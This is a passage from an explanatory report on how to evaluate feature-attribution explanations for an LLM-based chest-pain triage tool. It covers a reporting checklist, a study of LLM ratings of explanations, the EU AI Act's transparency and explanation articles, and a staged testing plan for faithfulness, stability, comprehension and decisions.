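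Coherence is the property most likely to mislead an evaluator, because it is another name for plausibility. Nauta and colleagues warn against using it to judge correctness, since an odd explanation may accurately describe bad reasoning. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that the tension between plausibility and faithfulness is greater for language models than for simpler models.

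Coherence can still be useful if researchers don't assume that a higher score is better. If they instruct the triage model to refer patients who wear glasses, clinicians should rate a faithful method *lower* on notes where the glasses changed the recommendation. If they rate it the same as on other notes, an officer can't notice this fault from the highlights.

Nauta and colleagues also list agreement between explanation methods under coherence. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their value functions and references and measuring the error in each. A disagreement is evidence of a problem only if it remains after these checks.

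### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items that a study should report with its scores. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. Here it is in condensed form, filled in for leave-one-out scores on triage notes:

| Item | Entry for the triage system |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output explained | The exact version of GPT-4o and its prompt; the probability of "refer urgently" |
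| 2. Features and display | Sentences; the two highest scores, with their signs |
| 3. Reference | The full note without the sentence |
| 4. Value function | Deletion; the share of replies that recommend referral |
| 5. Path or sampling | Every sentence deleted once |
| 6. Axioms | Symmetry and null player hold; efficiency doesn't |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | 100 replies per version; standard deviation of a score at most 0.07 |
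| 8. Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the prompt contains a planted rule |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measured result for each |
| 10. Known ways to fail | Repeated findings may all score near zero; shortened notes may look strange to the model |

The entries can be brief. The last entry in one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, for a credit-risk model, is a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that the scores understate their joint effect. A loan officer could respond by treating the two as one piece of information.

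The checklist covers the mathematics thoroughly, but none of its ten items concerns the person reading the explanation. A clinic should add items for what question the officer has and whether anyone has tested the display on officers.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Testing explanations on people is slow, so Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, asked whether an LLM could rate them instead. They used SHAP, LIME and three other methods to explain predictions from tables of data. GPT-5.4 rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, playing the roles of a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. It gave 138,016 ratings.

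To validate the LLM's ratings, 48 people rated explanations of a prediction about one telecoms customer. The main comparison used four text explanations. For six of the qualities, the table shows the LLM's average rating across the main text-only results and the correlation between the LLM's ranking of those four explanations and people's ranking.

| Quality | LLM's average rating | Correlation with people |
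|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.70 | 0.39 |
| Perceived simplicity | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Interpretability | 4.82 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | 4.23 | 0.80 |
| Transparency | 3.03 | 1.00 |
| Actionability | 2.89 | −0.89 |

The overall correlation between people's and the LLM's ratings was 0.69, based on 32 pairs of averages (four explanations rated on eight qualities). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call this strong alignment, but it may partly reflect differences between the qualities rather than between the explanations. If people and the LLM both tend to rate any explanation higher for clarity than for actionability, their averages will correlate even when they disagree about which explanation is better. The separate correlations for each quality avoid this problem, but each depends on only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. Agreement was lowest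 on actionability, the quality closest to decision support, where the LLM ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people.

The LLM's faithfulness ratings deserve even less weight. For SHAP and LIME, they barely correlated with a removal test (−0.13) but correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with three measures of stability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that the correlation with stability may partly reflect a general difference between the methods, because SHAP was more stable than LIME and also got higher faithfulness ratings. The LLM could not run the model, and its prompt named the method, so its ratings may just reflect each method's reputation in its training data. Consistent with this, the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings.

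When playing an end user, the LLM gave its lowest ratings for simplicity, clarity, interpretability and actionability. This is reason to suspect that explanations designed for developers may not suit anyone else. It isn't evidence about real end users, because the prompt told the LLM that it had no technical background and just wanted "a clear, simple explanation". A clinical officer, unlike this imaginary user, would also know a great deal about chest pain. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using LLM ratings to screen large numbers of explanations before studies with people. The ratings seem suitable for finding confusing wording, but a clinic shouldn't use them to decide whether an explanation is faithful or helps officers act.

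### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals separately with the people who use or oversee a system and the people its decisions affect. Its requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those for emergency patient triage and for assessing creditworthiness. Penda's clinics are in Kenya, but a European hospital with a similar triage tool would have to comply.

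As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of overreliance, and override it. Neither article requires a feature attribution or sets a minimum score on any test. But an explanation whose only proven effect is to make people accept more recommendations is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement on overreliance.

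Article 86, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and, in their view, adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". A refused borrower would therefore need to know the main elements of the refusal and how the loan officer used the system's recommendation. No attribution shows how the officer used it.

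These articles have different start dates. An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The general start date is 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, dates the amendments don't address stay the same, so Article 86 appears to apply already. But its practical effect is uncertain, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027.

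### An evaluation plan for the triage system

The clinic should decide which user question the explanation must answer before choosing an attribution method. If interviews show that officers most want to know whether the model would still recommend an urgent referral if a particular finding were wrong, the tests should replace an abnormal ECG with a normal one, because deleting it would answer a different question. The clinic also needs to set the probability at which the software recommends referral, the length of the highlights and the time officers have to read them, which may realistically be ten seconds for a bedside decision. The screen could mark any finding that would reverse the recommendation if it were wrong, and any pair of findings that would reverse it only if both were wrong.

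The next step is to test faithfulness on, say, 200 past notes that nobody used to develop the software. For each note, the clinic replaces the marked findings with normal ones and records whether the recommendation changes. It then does the same with an equal number of unmarked findings. Replacing the marked findings should change the recommendation far more often. The clinic should also plant a rule in the prompt and see whether the software finds it in 100 other notes. If it never misses, the true rate of misses is probably below 3%. If the software fails these tests, the clinic should stop describing the marks as the model's reasons. It could still offer highlights labeled as evidence and go straight to testing decisions.

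Software that passes can then be tested for **stability**. The clinic repeats the attribution on each note, then rewords the notes and reorders their sentences. When the recommendation's probability hardly changes, the attribution should mark the same findings at least nine times out of ten. If it doesn't, generating more replies per version may help. The clinic should separately report how often rewording changes the recommendation itself, since officers need to know this regardless of the highlights.

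To **test comprehension**, the clinic needs questions that officers can't answer from medical knowledge alone. It could prepare two versions of the model, instructing the first to recommend urgent referral if the patient has either chest pain at rest or an abnormal ECG, and the second only if the patient has both. Both versions recommend referral when a note contains both findings. Officers see such a note with the marks from one version, chosen at random, and say whether that version would still recommend referral if the ECG were normal. The answer is yes for the first version and no for the second, so officers who ignore the marks will be right half the time on average.

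The marks should raise that figure, because they would show a pair for one version and two separate findings for the other. Shapley values would not raise it. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 whenever a version's condition is met, each finding scores 0.4 in both versions, so officers who saw only those scores would have to guess. The clinic would need about 17 officers answering ten questions each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65%, if answers by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1. It can add Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale to find out what officers dislike about the display, but a high satisfaction score shouldn't make up for wrong answers.

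A randomized trial to **test decisions** is worth paying for only after that. Before the trial, the clinic should decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one. Afterward, it should report both kinds of error and the time officers took. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing any explanation with a human-written one, so a senior clinician could write short explanations for one group of officers. If even those don't improve decisions, better highlights probably won't either, and the clinic would do more good by improving the model.

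A new version of the model may rely on different findings, so the clinic should repeat the faithfulness and stability tests before each update. Neither takes any of the officers' time. If the marks are still accurate and officers see the same display, the clinic doesn't need to repeat the comprehension test. It should consider a new trial if the model has become much more or less accurate, because that could change how carefully officers check its advice.
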